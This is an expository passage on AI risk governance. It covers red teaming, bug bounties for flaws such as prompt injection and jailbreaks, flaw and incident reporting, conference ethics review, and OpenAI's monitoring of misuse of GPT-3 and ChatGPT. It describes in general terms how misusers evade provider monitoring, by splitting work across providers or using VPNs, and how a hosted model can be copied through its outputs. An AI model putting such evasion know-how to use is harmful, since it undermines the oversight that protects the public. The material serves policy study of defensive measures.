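Brundage and Avin returned to the subject in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report with many co-authors on how outsiders could check AI companies' claims about the safety of their systems. It recommended that every organisation developing AI run red team exercises and share its methods. A growing number of company laboratories already had red teams, but few AI developers knew much about how attackers think.

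The co-authors also suggested a community of red teamers drawn from many organisations. Small companies could then use specialists they couldn't afford to employ, and the specialists would see the same attack turn up in different places. Trade secrets might make this difficult, particularly in competitive businesses such as self-driving cars. If the members all used the same methods, they would overlook the same things, and everyone would feel safer than they should.

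A red team can show that a system is weak much more easily than it can show that the system is strong. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" raised the question of whether red teams could find most of the serious flaws in AI systems or whether there were too many ways to attack them. Since a language model accepts any text, a team that tries 10,000 messages without finding a flaw has learned only about messages similar to those.

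Red teams also need somewhere to send their findings. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* asked developers to share what they learned, but *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still called for a system to pass those lessons on. It proposed a coordinating centre that would label each report and forward it to that label's subscribers. Meta, for example, would receive reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency might receive all reports on cybersecurity. Testers who acted in good faith would be promised protection from legal action, known as a "safe harbour".

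The 2018 report had some influence on this work through the authors it shares with the 2020 report. The red teams themselves are harder to credit to it, because large software companies had employed red teams long before 2018 and could have assigned them to their AI products anyway.

### Paying strangers to find flaws

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws privately, giving them a legal alternative to selling the flaws or posting them online. The 2018 report asked whether companies should offer bounties for flaws specific to AI, and whether a government or charity might pay when the maker couldn't, as with free software written by volunteers. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* later recommended trials of bounties for bias and safety problems. Until then, people who found such problems, for example that an algorithm treated black patients unfairly, had mostly gone to the press.

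"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" acknowledged that the comparison with software was imperfect. AI had no agreed practices for handling newly discovered flaws, and some flaws had no ready fix. The paper suggested that a company might still reasonably pay for a report of a flaw it couldn't fix, because it could at least tell its users about the problem.

Piao and colleagues took 264 AI companies from a market research firm's product lists and looked for their policies on reporting flaws. They found that 40 per cent offered rewards, while 36 per cent had no public way to report a flaw. Only 18 per cent mentioned flaws specific to AI. The researchers then counted which of these flaws the policies accepted.

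| Type of flaw | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in text the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but companies fairly clearly want to hear about flaws that resemble ordinary security problems and about attacks that would let someone copy their model. They are much less willing to reward reports that the model has produced something it shouldn't. Yet most incidents in a sample of 320 public incidents involving companies from the study concerned harmful content.

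Some of the companies' reasons for excluding reports match what Shevlane and Dafoe had said about patches. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because "fully mitigating" them "may be completely infeasible", and OpenAI wrote of problems that "cannot be fixed directly". Shevlane and Dafoe had been thinking of weaknesses in society, whereas the companies could not properly repair weaknesses in the models themselves. Other companies excluded reports because the behaviour was expected or because they couldn't reproduce it.

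Some companies that exclude a problem still accept reports of it through a separate channel, without the usual reward, and Google has a dedicated programme for abuse of its products. Paying for every false statement by a chatbot would quickly become expensive. Still, a researcher who wants to report a jailbreak responsibly may not know whether the company wants the report. Piao and colleagues studied published policies, so they could not see how companies treated the reports they received.

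The timing suggests that these policies changed more because of AI products than because of the 2018 report. The earliest change the researchers found came in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty program. Few other companies changed their policies until 2023, when chatbots had become popular, and at least 20 did so in 2024. Thirteen of the companies with publicly visible rewards set separate rewards for AI flaws. Nine paid more for them than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

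The think tank Rethink Priorities doubted that bounties would always remain useful. Its *AI Safety Bounties*, which drew heavily on the 2020 report, warned that as models become more capable, a bounty encourages more people to bring out behaviour that is itself dangerous. Making a weak chatbot write an insult does no damage, but a successful test of a much stronger model might produce dangerous output, and the tester would have a copy.

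### Where to send a report

An ordinary software flaw can usually be fixed by the software's maker alone. A jailbreak that works on one company's chatbot often works on its competitors' too, so whoever finds one may have to report it to several companies. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and public databases, and concluded that AI was "decades behind" software in this respect.

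They defined a flaw broadly, as any condition that lets an AI system break a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a breach of policy has occurred. The 12 systems accepted different mixes of flaws and incidents. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems let people report anonymously. Researchers often didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and some flaws ended up on social media instead.

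Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers passed reports of flaws on to competitors, even when the competitors' models probably had the same flaw. A company that has fixed its own chatbot has no commercial reason to help competitors fix theirs. In software, coordinating bodies such as CERT at Carnegie Mellon University partly solve this problem because they can tell all the affected makers at once. CERT had begun to accept reports of AI flaws, but the researchers found that few AI specialists knew about it.

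The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and then built a single form, also called FLARE-AI. Only six of its fields are compulsory, and further questions appear if, for example, someone could exploit the flaw maliciously. The reporter can then send the completed form to several developers, databases and agencies at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the form, and several of the organisations consulted promised to connect their own systems.

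By mid-2026 the team had tried prototypes with security researchers but had not measured whether more people reported flaws or companies fixed them sooner. A shared system is also risky because a central collection of unfixed flaws would be useful to attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing the reports, but each recipient still has to keep its copy secure.

Disclosing a flaw to AI companies doesn't give them a fix if none exists. If five companies learn about a jailbreak on the same day, they can all block it, but a reworded version may still work against all of them.

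### Information-sharing centres

The 2018 report cited Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) as a precedent for sharing dangerous capabilities with trusted parties. The efforts that followed were mostly used for what ISACs were originally set up to do, which is to share news of attacks and flaws.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* explained that a company that discloses an AI incident takes all the embarrassment, while everyone else benefits from the lesson. It called for a neutral organisation to collect reports in confidence and remove the names. The Partnership on AI had already started a public database of AI incidents, but volunteers and contractors compiled it from public sources, so it left out incidents that companies had kept secret.

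In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a guide for companies that wanted to share information about AI flaws and incidents voluntarily (CISA, 2025). That July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the job to the White House's cybersecurity office, the Department of Homeland Security and a Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

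IT-ISAC, which was already such a centre, objected to the idea. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, it welcomed the interest in sharing but wanted the government to use the existing centres. The objection is reasonable for a threat such as an AI-written phishing message sent to a bank, since banks already exchange warnings about phishing. It is weaker for a flaw in a widely used model, which may affect banks, hospitals and power companies on the same day.

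The AI-ISAC was slow to appear. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a senior CISA official called it the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. Other projects started in the meantime. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The next month an industry alliance that includes Nvidia announced plans for its own information exchange, according to Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026).

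Having so many projects could recreate the problem that Longpre and colleagues found with reporting forms. The projects also did not all involve the same people. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported in October that CISA, which wrote the 2025 guide, had no visible part in the government's newest AI security project.

In November the government's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that used AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits over the information they share, was then close to expiring. Without that protection, a company's lawyers would have another reason to advise against reporting attacks.

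### Laws that require incident reports

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* said that experience with voluntary sharing might one day guide governments that wanted to require it. Several governments began requiring it before the voluntary systems were finished. Longpre and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires incident reports for high-risk AI systems.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours. It covers developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

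These laws address the incentive problem more directly than any voluntary scheme. A company must now weigh the embarrassment of reporting an incident against a fine, and it knows that its largest competitors have the same duty. But a $1 million fine is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, and the state can punish a failure to report only if it learns of the incident some other way.

The laws cover much less than the reporting systems do. California's definition of a critical incident is mostly about deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so it leaves out nearly all the flaws that bounty hunters and red teams find. The reports also go to the government, not to other developers with the same problem. And a duty to report harm after it has happened does not affect a company's decision about what to publish. A researcher who discovers a phrase that jailbreaks five companies' chatbots,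 but hasn't hurt anyone with it, still has to report it to each company separately or hope that all five accept the same form.

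## Review before publication at conferences and companies

A law on incident reports applies only after something has gone wrong, when the research behind it may have been public for years. The 2018 report raised the question of whether researchers should assess risky work before publishing it, and most researchers surveyed in 2019 favoured at least an hour's discussion. In 2020 the NeurIPS conference introduced a form of assessment for every submitted paper.

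### The NeurIPS process of 2020

Shevlane traces the idea to a different proposal, which the computer scientist Brent Hecht and others published in March 2018, a month after the report. They complained that papers described the benefits of computing research to society but left out the harms, and they saw peer review as a stage at which someone could ask about both. The organisers of NeurIPS 2020 also had a more immediate reason, because researchers on Twitter had attacked a few papers from the previous year's conference, including one that generated a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice.

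Authors first added a "broader impact statement" to their paper, discussing the good and bad effects the work might have. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and if the work was very theoretical, they could write that the requirement did not apply. The usual technical reviewers then read the paper, and they or the area chair who oversaw them could flag it as raising an ethical problem. If a flagged paper was otherwise likely to be accepted, it went to ethics reviewers, drawn from a pool of 22 people with expertise in subjects such as fairness and AI policy, whose opinion informed the final decision. A poor impact statement was not grounds for rejection, though a good one could help a paper that had raised concerns get accepted.

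Thirteen papers went through ethics review that year, and the conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds, while accepting about 1,900 papers in all. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2020) reported the four rejections, but *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) states that the conference could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. The four may have had other weaknesses too, or the later paper's claim may come from confusion with the rule about poor impact statements.

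The organisers deliberately gave authors little guidance. One organiser, whom Shevlane calls Taylor, expected the first year's statements to serve as precedents for later ones.

### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst et al., 2021) collected all 1,898 statements from the 2020 conference. According to figures Shevlane takes from that work, the average statement was about seven sentences long, and around 90 per cent of papers discussed impacts instead of claiming an exemption. Compliance was high, but researchers can write seven sentences without much thought.

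Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of 300 broader impact statements. The statements covered privacy, jobs and the environment, as well as efficiency and robustness, which are closer to ordinary technical merits. They varied in how specific they were and how certain they sounded, and some included recommendations for reducing harm.

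Shevlane quotes a survey of researchers from that year that helps explain the variation. Some respondents felt unqualified or resented one more task before the deadline, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued the exercise because it made them reflect.

### From a statement to a checklist

In 2021 NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement. Authors instead filled in a checklist, which included a question on whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. Its examples of such effects included disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance. The conference also recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them flagged papers, whether or not the papers were likely to be accepted. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) explains that the reviews were meant to be "educational, not prohibitive".

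Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or about 3 per cent. The organisers accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight eventually got in. They rejected a ninth because the authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due. Another paper, submitted to a separate track for datasets, was rejected partly on ethical grounds.

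Reviewers had trouble agreeing on which papers to flag. As part of a wider experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three of the 42 flagged papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one, so the committees were not flagging at random.

The specialists often disagreed as well. Where a paper had two ethics reviews, both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35 per cent of cases, and they split in another 26 per cent. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers merely because they disliked them. The technical reviewers had also missed papers on generating faces and voices, which the organisers found late in the process by searching for keywords.

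The number of flagged papers also seems to depend on how a conference asks reviewers about ethics. NAACL (2021), a conference on language processing, asked reviewers to consider a set of ethics questions for each paper, and they sent 8 per cent of main-track submissions to its ethics committee. Language research may raise more ethical problems than machine learning in general, but the gap is so large that the questions probably explain part of it.

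In 2022, NeurIPS confirmed ethical issues in 31 submissions (NeurIPS, 2022). The ethics chairs considered 25 of these serious and recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four. The following year, reviewers flagged 502 papers, or 3.77 per cent, and 396 people volunteered as ethics reviewers (Chen, Mackey and Poland, 2023, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process*). The process had grown since 2020, when it covered 13 papers, but it still rarely prevented a paper from being published.

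### What the conferences require in 2026

In its current handbook (2026), NeurIPS keeps the checklist compulsory and does not require a section on broader impacts. Authors should still consider possible harms and may discuss them anywhere in the paper, but the discussion no longer gets extra space. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors for openness about negative effects, and answering "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason for rejection.

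Under its code of ethics, NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. It also tells authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct, and to follow responsible disclosure when they expose a security flaw. These rules resemble ideas in the 2018 report, but the handbook does not name the report as their source.

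Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs can do so in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) described such rejections as rare and reserved for gross violations of the code, and said it had invited the authors to revise and resubmit their papers.

Other conferences have similar rules. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for language-processing conferences, largely based its checklist on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, and it expects authors to discuss effects on society in the paper itself. ICML still used an impact statement in 2025, in which authors who had trained on copyrighted material were supposed to address the legal question. For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires a section on how authors used AI in their own work, which may help catch invented citations but doesn't address how other people might use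 the results.

### Why conference review seldom stops risky work

Shevlane argues that the NeurIPS process has more influence on how researchers write about risk than on the risk itself. His example is a 2021 paper on recognising people by the way they play chess. The paper implied that the method would also work on other behaviour, such as writing style, which could unmask anonymous authors. The programme chairs asked for more discussion of this. The team added a section arguing that researchers should study identification in a harmless setting before anyone develops it for a dangerous one, and the conference accepted the paper.

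He took notes on the reviews of only 14 papers. The organisers' account is a little more favourable. Bengio and colleagues report that some ethics reviewers asked for extra experiments, a different dataset or limits on distributing the code, but they agree that in many cases reviewers simply recommended more reflection.

Review can also come too late, since NeurIPS still lets authors post preprints before it has reviewed them. If it then rejects a paper, the authors lose the credit of a NeurIPS publication, but anyone who wants to misuse the method can still read about it.

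Physicists tried something stricter in 1939. Leo Szilard, who feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb, helped persuade colleagues to send papers on nuclear fission to the journal *Physical Review*, which would record when it received them but delay publication. The authors could then prove they had made a discovery first without revealing it. The 2018 report described much the same arrangement for AI. Szilard's plan failed because a French team published the key result in *Nature*. An AI conference has even less control, because researchers can publish preprints without a journal.

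Shevlane also thinks a single paper is usually the wrong thing to assess. Backpropagation, the algorithm that adjusts a neural network's weights during training, appeared in a 1986 paper but became important only after other researchers combined it with newer techniques and much faster computers. No ethics reviewer in 1986 could have listed its uses. Most NeurIPS papers cover general methods like this, and fewer than 20 per cent of those at the 2019 conference came under "Applications". Exempting very general work from impact statements is therefore reasonable for each author, but it leaves out many of the papers that may matter most.

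Even when a paper has an obvious use, its authors rarely learn who is using it. A researcher who publishes a better face-recognition method usually doesn't know which companies and police forces have adopted it, and has no right to stop them. This may be why ethics reviews focus on what authors can control. When one team submitted brain recordings from volunteers wearing a headband that measured their mental workload, the ethics reviewers asked about data protection, although the volunteers had consented and the data were anonymous. The reviewers did not focus on how an employer might use such a headband.

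Authors also have good reason to keep their statements bland. An academic whom Shevlane calls Khal asked why anyone would let a paper be rejected because a reviewer disagreed with an ethical opinion in it. Khal saw colleagues who worked on training algorithms write that more efficient methods might reduce carbon emissions, a claim that nobody was likely to dispute. Several interviewees thought that companies had lawyers and publicity staff check their researchers' statements, because a journalist could turn a frank admission into a headline.

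In a paper on training simulated robots, submitted to ICLR in 2022, the authors warned that the research might contribute to AI that escapes human control. A reviewer said the warning lacked nuance and asked them to address the implications of their own paper. They replaced it with a statement that they could foresee no negative social impact. The reviewer had a point, because one such paper is unlikely to cause a disaster of that kind, but if every author reasons this way, no paper will mention a danger that thousands of papers create together.

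Rejecting papers is also too crude a response to this kind of danger. An AI safety researcher told Shevlane that the riskiest papers are often roughly the best ones, because they do most to make AI more capable. The 2020 conference gave a Best Paper award to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, even though OpenAI itself was worried about misuse of the model. A conference that rejected papers for advancing AI too far would have to reject some of the papers it now gives awards to.

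One researcher who defended the impact statements conceded that a single paper may be the wrong scale for thinking about society, but worried that most people would never think about it unless some part of the scientific process made them. Shevlane did not measure whether the process changed what researchers later chose to work on, so it may have improved their judgement in ways that the rejection figures don't reflect. Better judgement would still do little about a dangerous paper that someone has already written.

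### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

In May 2021 the Partnership on AI, the non-profit that Salesforce had consulted about CTRL, suggested a broader approach. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* drew on two years of meetings and made six recommendations.

| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report what the work contributes and why, what it might lead to, and how much computing power it took |
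| Individual researchers | Make it normal to discuss the consequences of research |
| Research leaders | Review possible consequences early, when plans can still change |
| Research leaders | Commend researchers who point out harmful consequences |
| Conferences and journals | Assess how well authors have dealt with the consequences of their work |
| Conferences and journals | Set up a separate review of the danger itself, with experts from several fields |

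The separate review addressed the problem Khal described. Suppose researchers admit in a voice-cloning paper that fraudsters could use their method. The ordinary reviewers would give them credit for a thorough discussion. A different panel would decide whether to publish the whole paper, cut some details, release the work in stages or give the code only to vetted people. If the same reviewers did both jobs, researchers who were honest about the risks would be giving those reviewers arguments against their own paper.

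The separation can't be complete, because a frank discussion may still alert the panel to a danger it would have missed. The Partnership therefore warned panels not to judge a paper only by the risks its authors had listed. It also suggested that authors discuss the risks their own paper adds and cite earlier work for familiar ones, so that face recognition papers don't all repeat the same paragraph about surveillance. The discussion might take only a sentence in an incremental paper but much more in a breakthrough. The Partnership recognized that expecting more discussion for bigger advances might tempt authors to play down their contributions.

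The white paper's documented connection to the 2018 report is fairly modest. It cites the report in a footnote as a fuller discussion of malicious use and acknowledges feedback from Brundage and Belfield. Ovadya was among the main contributors, and the paper cites his work with Whittlestone on ways to restrict a release. It presents OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and the NeurIPS impact statements as recent trials to build on.

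There is little evidence that anyone adopted the recommendations. NeurIPS announced its checklist in March 2021, two months before the white paper appeared, and ACL Rolling Review credits NeurIPS and two other sources for its own checklist. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook recommends guidance from the Partnership, but that guidance covers synthetic media. Conference practice now matches much of the fifth recommendation, and conferences have ethics reviewers from several fields, so the white paper may have encouraged a change that had already begun. However, conferences have not given those reviewers the power to decide how much of a dangerous paper to publish.

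### Review inside companies

A company can stop a paper before anyone outside has seen it, which a conference can't. The Partnership noted that some companies already reviewed research internally but rarely published the details. It also recognised that caution is hard to tell from commercial secrecy. As one remedy, it suggested that authors disclose their funding and any changes their employer had made to the paper. NeurIPS now requires a statement about funding and competing interests, but that statement does not cover an employer's edits, and no disclosure rule can apply to a paper the employer never releases.

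According to Shevlane, OpenAI's research team delayed the GPT-3 paper and filled it with analysis of the model's weaknesses because they feared the paper would speed up progress before the world was ready. The delay also kept a successful method from OpenAI's competitors for a while.

The best-known recent case looks much more commercial. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish by introducing stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several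 staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

Current and former researchers also said the company had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Those whose papers were delayed may not know every reason for the delay.

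The reported restrictions only partly fit the 2018 report's warning about companies using safety as an excuse for secrecy. A paper showing that Google's model is worse than a competitor's would be of almost no use to a criminal, so it is hard to think of a security reason for withholding it. Coordinated disclosure would, however, justify delaying a paper on flaws in OpenAI's models while OpenAI fixed them, though not withholding it permanently.

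A six-month wait is harder to judge. Like staged release, it could help defenders, but only if the company warned them. The word "strategic" suggests that competition was the main concern. If so, DeepMind was protecting its intellectual property, as AI companies already did before 2018, more than it was using safety as a pretext.

The head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, warned that the restrictions would slow innovation across the field. Start-ups have an interest in free research from larger companies, but the warning is plausible because so much of the field builds on a paper Google researchers published in 2017. It described the transformer, the neural network design behind GPT-2 and most language models since. A current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

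An ethics reviewer would almost certainly have passed the transformer paper, because it described a general method with no particular harmful use. But a company has reason to keep a general method secret, since competitors can use it across their products. Companies may therefore hold back basic research that conference reviewers would pass, and publish a narrower paper on, say, voice fraud because it has little commercial value.

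## GPT-3 and after: use through a company's servers

A company can let people use a model without giving them a copy. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. In June 2020, OpenAI announced an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and got back GPT-3's continuation. Brundage and colleagues had called this arrangement central access licensing.

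GPT-3 could do many tasks without further training. A shop that wanted to sort complaints by subject could write a prompt, the text given to the model, containing three correctly labeled complaints and a fourth with no label. GPT-3 would often supply the missing label. Developers had previously needed their own copy of a model to adapt it to a task like this, so Shevlane thinks GPT-3's flexibility made it more practical to offer access through a company's servers.

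### Why OpenAI sold access

The interface began around January 2020 as an internal tool to let more of OpenAI's staff try its largest models. Cameron, the senior employee who had worried about GPT-2, told Shevlane that people soon realised it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Cameron thought showing that OpenAI could make money would help that relationship.

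OpenAI had a safety motive as well. Its announcement of the API, cited in *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), raised the concern that people could use an openly released model to mass-produce disinformation. Robin, another employee, saw the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". There was also a practical reason for the API, since few people could have run GPT-3 themselves. Connor Leahy, the student who had rebuilt GPT-2, put the cost of the necessary hardware at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

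OpenAI probably built a public product for commercial reasons, while safety concerns better explain the rules it attached. The two motives also conflicted. The researchers had hoped GPT-3 would go largely unnoticed, but OpenAI needed customers, and in July 2020 early users drew much attention to the model by showing that it could write working software. Shevlane suspects that OpenAI would have kept the model private for a long time even if it had never sold access.

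The 2018 report probably had little to do with the decision. Central access was already common in industry, so OpenAI didn't need to get the idea from the report, and the report's co-authors at OpenAI had left it out of their own summary. The co-authors may have had more influence on the rules, because Clark led OpenAI's policy team and Brundage worked on it, but Robin traced the thinking behind the rules to GPT-2 rather than the report.

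### How OpenAI controlled the use of GPT-3

At first people had to join a waiting list to use GPT-3. From November 2021 anyone in an approved country could sign up, though the list of 152 countries in March 2022 did not include China or Russia. Developers also needed OpenAI's approval to launch a product built on GPT-3.

OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses case by case. Staff asked some developers for test accounts and tried to misuse their products. They also rejected products that were too open-ended, since a website that passed any request on to GPT-3 would have let strangers get around all the other rules. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable.

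Customers paid for what they used, up to a quota that they could apply to increase. In February 2022 the largest model cost two cents per 1,000 tokens, the chunks of words that language models process. A fraudster would have paid $5,000 to generate a million emails of 250 tokens each. Brundage and colleagues had hoped that charging for each use might deter misuse, but this price could deter only fraudsters who expected to earn less than half a cent per email.

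By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, too many for anyone to read, so OpenAI built programs to flag suspicious text, including one that recognised political content. In April 2021 OpenAI found through its monitoring that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. It asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players then complained about privacy and false alarms, such as the filter catching a mention of an "8-year-old laptop". Robin said that OpenAI had acted early on political content but hadn't expected this problem. If the game had used a downloaded copy of the model, OpenAI could not have seen the stories or asked for the filter.

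In the summer of 2020, Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, had no access of his own to GPT-3, so he got a doctoral student to run his prompts. He posted the results as self-help articles, about one a day for two weeks, without saying that a machine had written them. One reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. OpenAI did not stop Porr, who ended the experiment himself. The articles contained nothing suspicious, and OpenAI couldn't see from its servers that he was publishing them without disclosing how they were written.

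Finer controls also led OpenAI to consider more kinds of harm. In 2019 it worried mainly about fake text spreading online, but its rules for GPT-3 also covered medical diagnosis, extracting personal information and classifying people by protected characteristics. GPT-2 could probably have done some of these things, but OpenAI could not forbid one use of a downloaded model while allowing another. Shevlane argues that laboratories mostly discuss the risks they can do something about.

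### Structured access

Shevlane generalised from GPT-3 to a theory of "structured access", in which a developer controls how people interact with an AI system. The controls have to prevent harmful use and stop users from getting round the restrictions by altering or rebuilding the system.

The theory depends on a model being both information and a tool. People can copy and study a file of weights, but on the right computer they can also use it to write an essay or sort social media posts. A developer that shares only part of the information can't separate good uses from bad ones. Microsoft, for example, released DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive replies, without the code needed to get text out of it. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for any purpose. The staged release of GPT-2 had a similar weakness, because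 the smaller versions were worse at harmless tasks too.

A provider that keeps a model on its own servers and sells access to it can allow some tasks and customers and refuse others. For example, a provider that doesn't want its language model to give medical diagnoses can turn away customers who want it for that purpose, instead of removing everything about medicine from the training data. If a permitted use proves harmful, the provider can stop it, which it couldn't do if customers had their own copies of the model.

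These rules are of little use if customers can take the model and retrain it. Researchers have tried to protect downloadable models, for instance by adding weights that ruin the model's performance if anyone changes them. Shevlane thinks such protection is hard to achieve and strongly prefers to keep the model on a server. His chapter cites the 2018 report when discussing malicious intent, and Dafoe commented on a draft of the chapter, but its main example of controlled access is GPT-3, not the report's proposal.

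Brundage and colleagues had asked how long central access could last before outsiders built the same system. GPT-3 took over 100 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, which gave OpenAI more time. A close substitute for GPT-2 had appeared within months. In February 2022, about two years after GPT-3 was trained, nobody had released an open version of the same size. Cameron had expected the advantage to last "a year, at best". Downloadable rivals came later, and they limit how much any one provider's rules can achieve.

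OpenAI also published the idea behind GPT-3 but did not release the model. Its paper showed that a familiar method produced striking new abilities when used with far more data and computing power. Several groups, including some in China, went on to build similar models. Leahy thought nearly all the damage from GPT-3 was done when the paper came out. A provider's rules prevent people from misusing its model but do not slow a rival laboratory that has read the paper.

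### Whether a provider can recognise misuse

In 2024, OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse of its models. The reports suggest that a provider can often recognise a malicious user but has much more trouble recognising a single malicious request.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described seven operations. One group, probably in Cambodia, posed as lawyers who could recover money people had lost to earlier scams. It used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, mostly to translate messages to and from its victims. Many honest people ask for a letter in American English or in the style of a lawyer, so those requests alone are weak evidence of fraud, but accounts in the same group also asked for fake bar association membership cards.

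Other users revealed themselves more plainly. Members of a romance scam that targeted Indonesian men asked ChatGPT for daily reports listing each victim's "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. Some described themselves as scam workers, and one gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice. In another case, investigators inferred that users who claimed to work for a Hong Kong company were probably in mainland China, partly because they wrote in simplified Chinese.

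These reports count only the operations OpenAI found, so they can't show what share of misuse it catches. They probably overrepresent careless criminals, because someone who splits a fraud into innocent-looking requests or runs a model on their own computer is less likely to appear in them.

OpenAI also knows little about what happens after its models produce an answer. The romance scammers' messages suggested that they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this, and a scammer may well exaggerate when reporting to a boss. Influence is even harder to measure. In a Russian-linked operation, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the use of AI.

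Refusing a request doesn't necessarily prevent the harm either. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The refusal may have caused some inconvenience, but the wider effort had other ways to do the work, with at least hundreds of staff and AI models running on its own computers.

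People can also split a job between providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not necessarily the videos. The video company might see a request for an ordinary street scene without knowing that it was for a propaganda campaign.

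Even so, monitoring can reveal more than the misuse of AI. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described an investigation that started with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a fake think tank with copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

A case from October 2026 shows what monitoring can find and what it can miss. Russian operators were running a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so they used VPNs, services that hide a user's location. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence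 Operations* (2026). Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reported that much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians. OpenAI learned about the operation largely from the operators' reports, so a program that checked only for propaganda might have missed it.

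### Copying a model through its answers

Brundage and colleagues foresaw that customers might attempt model extraction, for instance by training another model on a hosted model's answers. Probabilities help a copier more than the answers alone. If someone types "The capital of France is", the word "Paris" gives the copier one fact, but a list of the most likely next words, with their probabilities, also shows how the model ranks the alternatives. By default, OpenAI showed users only GPT-3's five most likely next tokens. Robin thought this kind of copying would be a problem only with the largest customers, because it took more queries than a few hundred dollars could buy.

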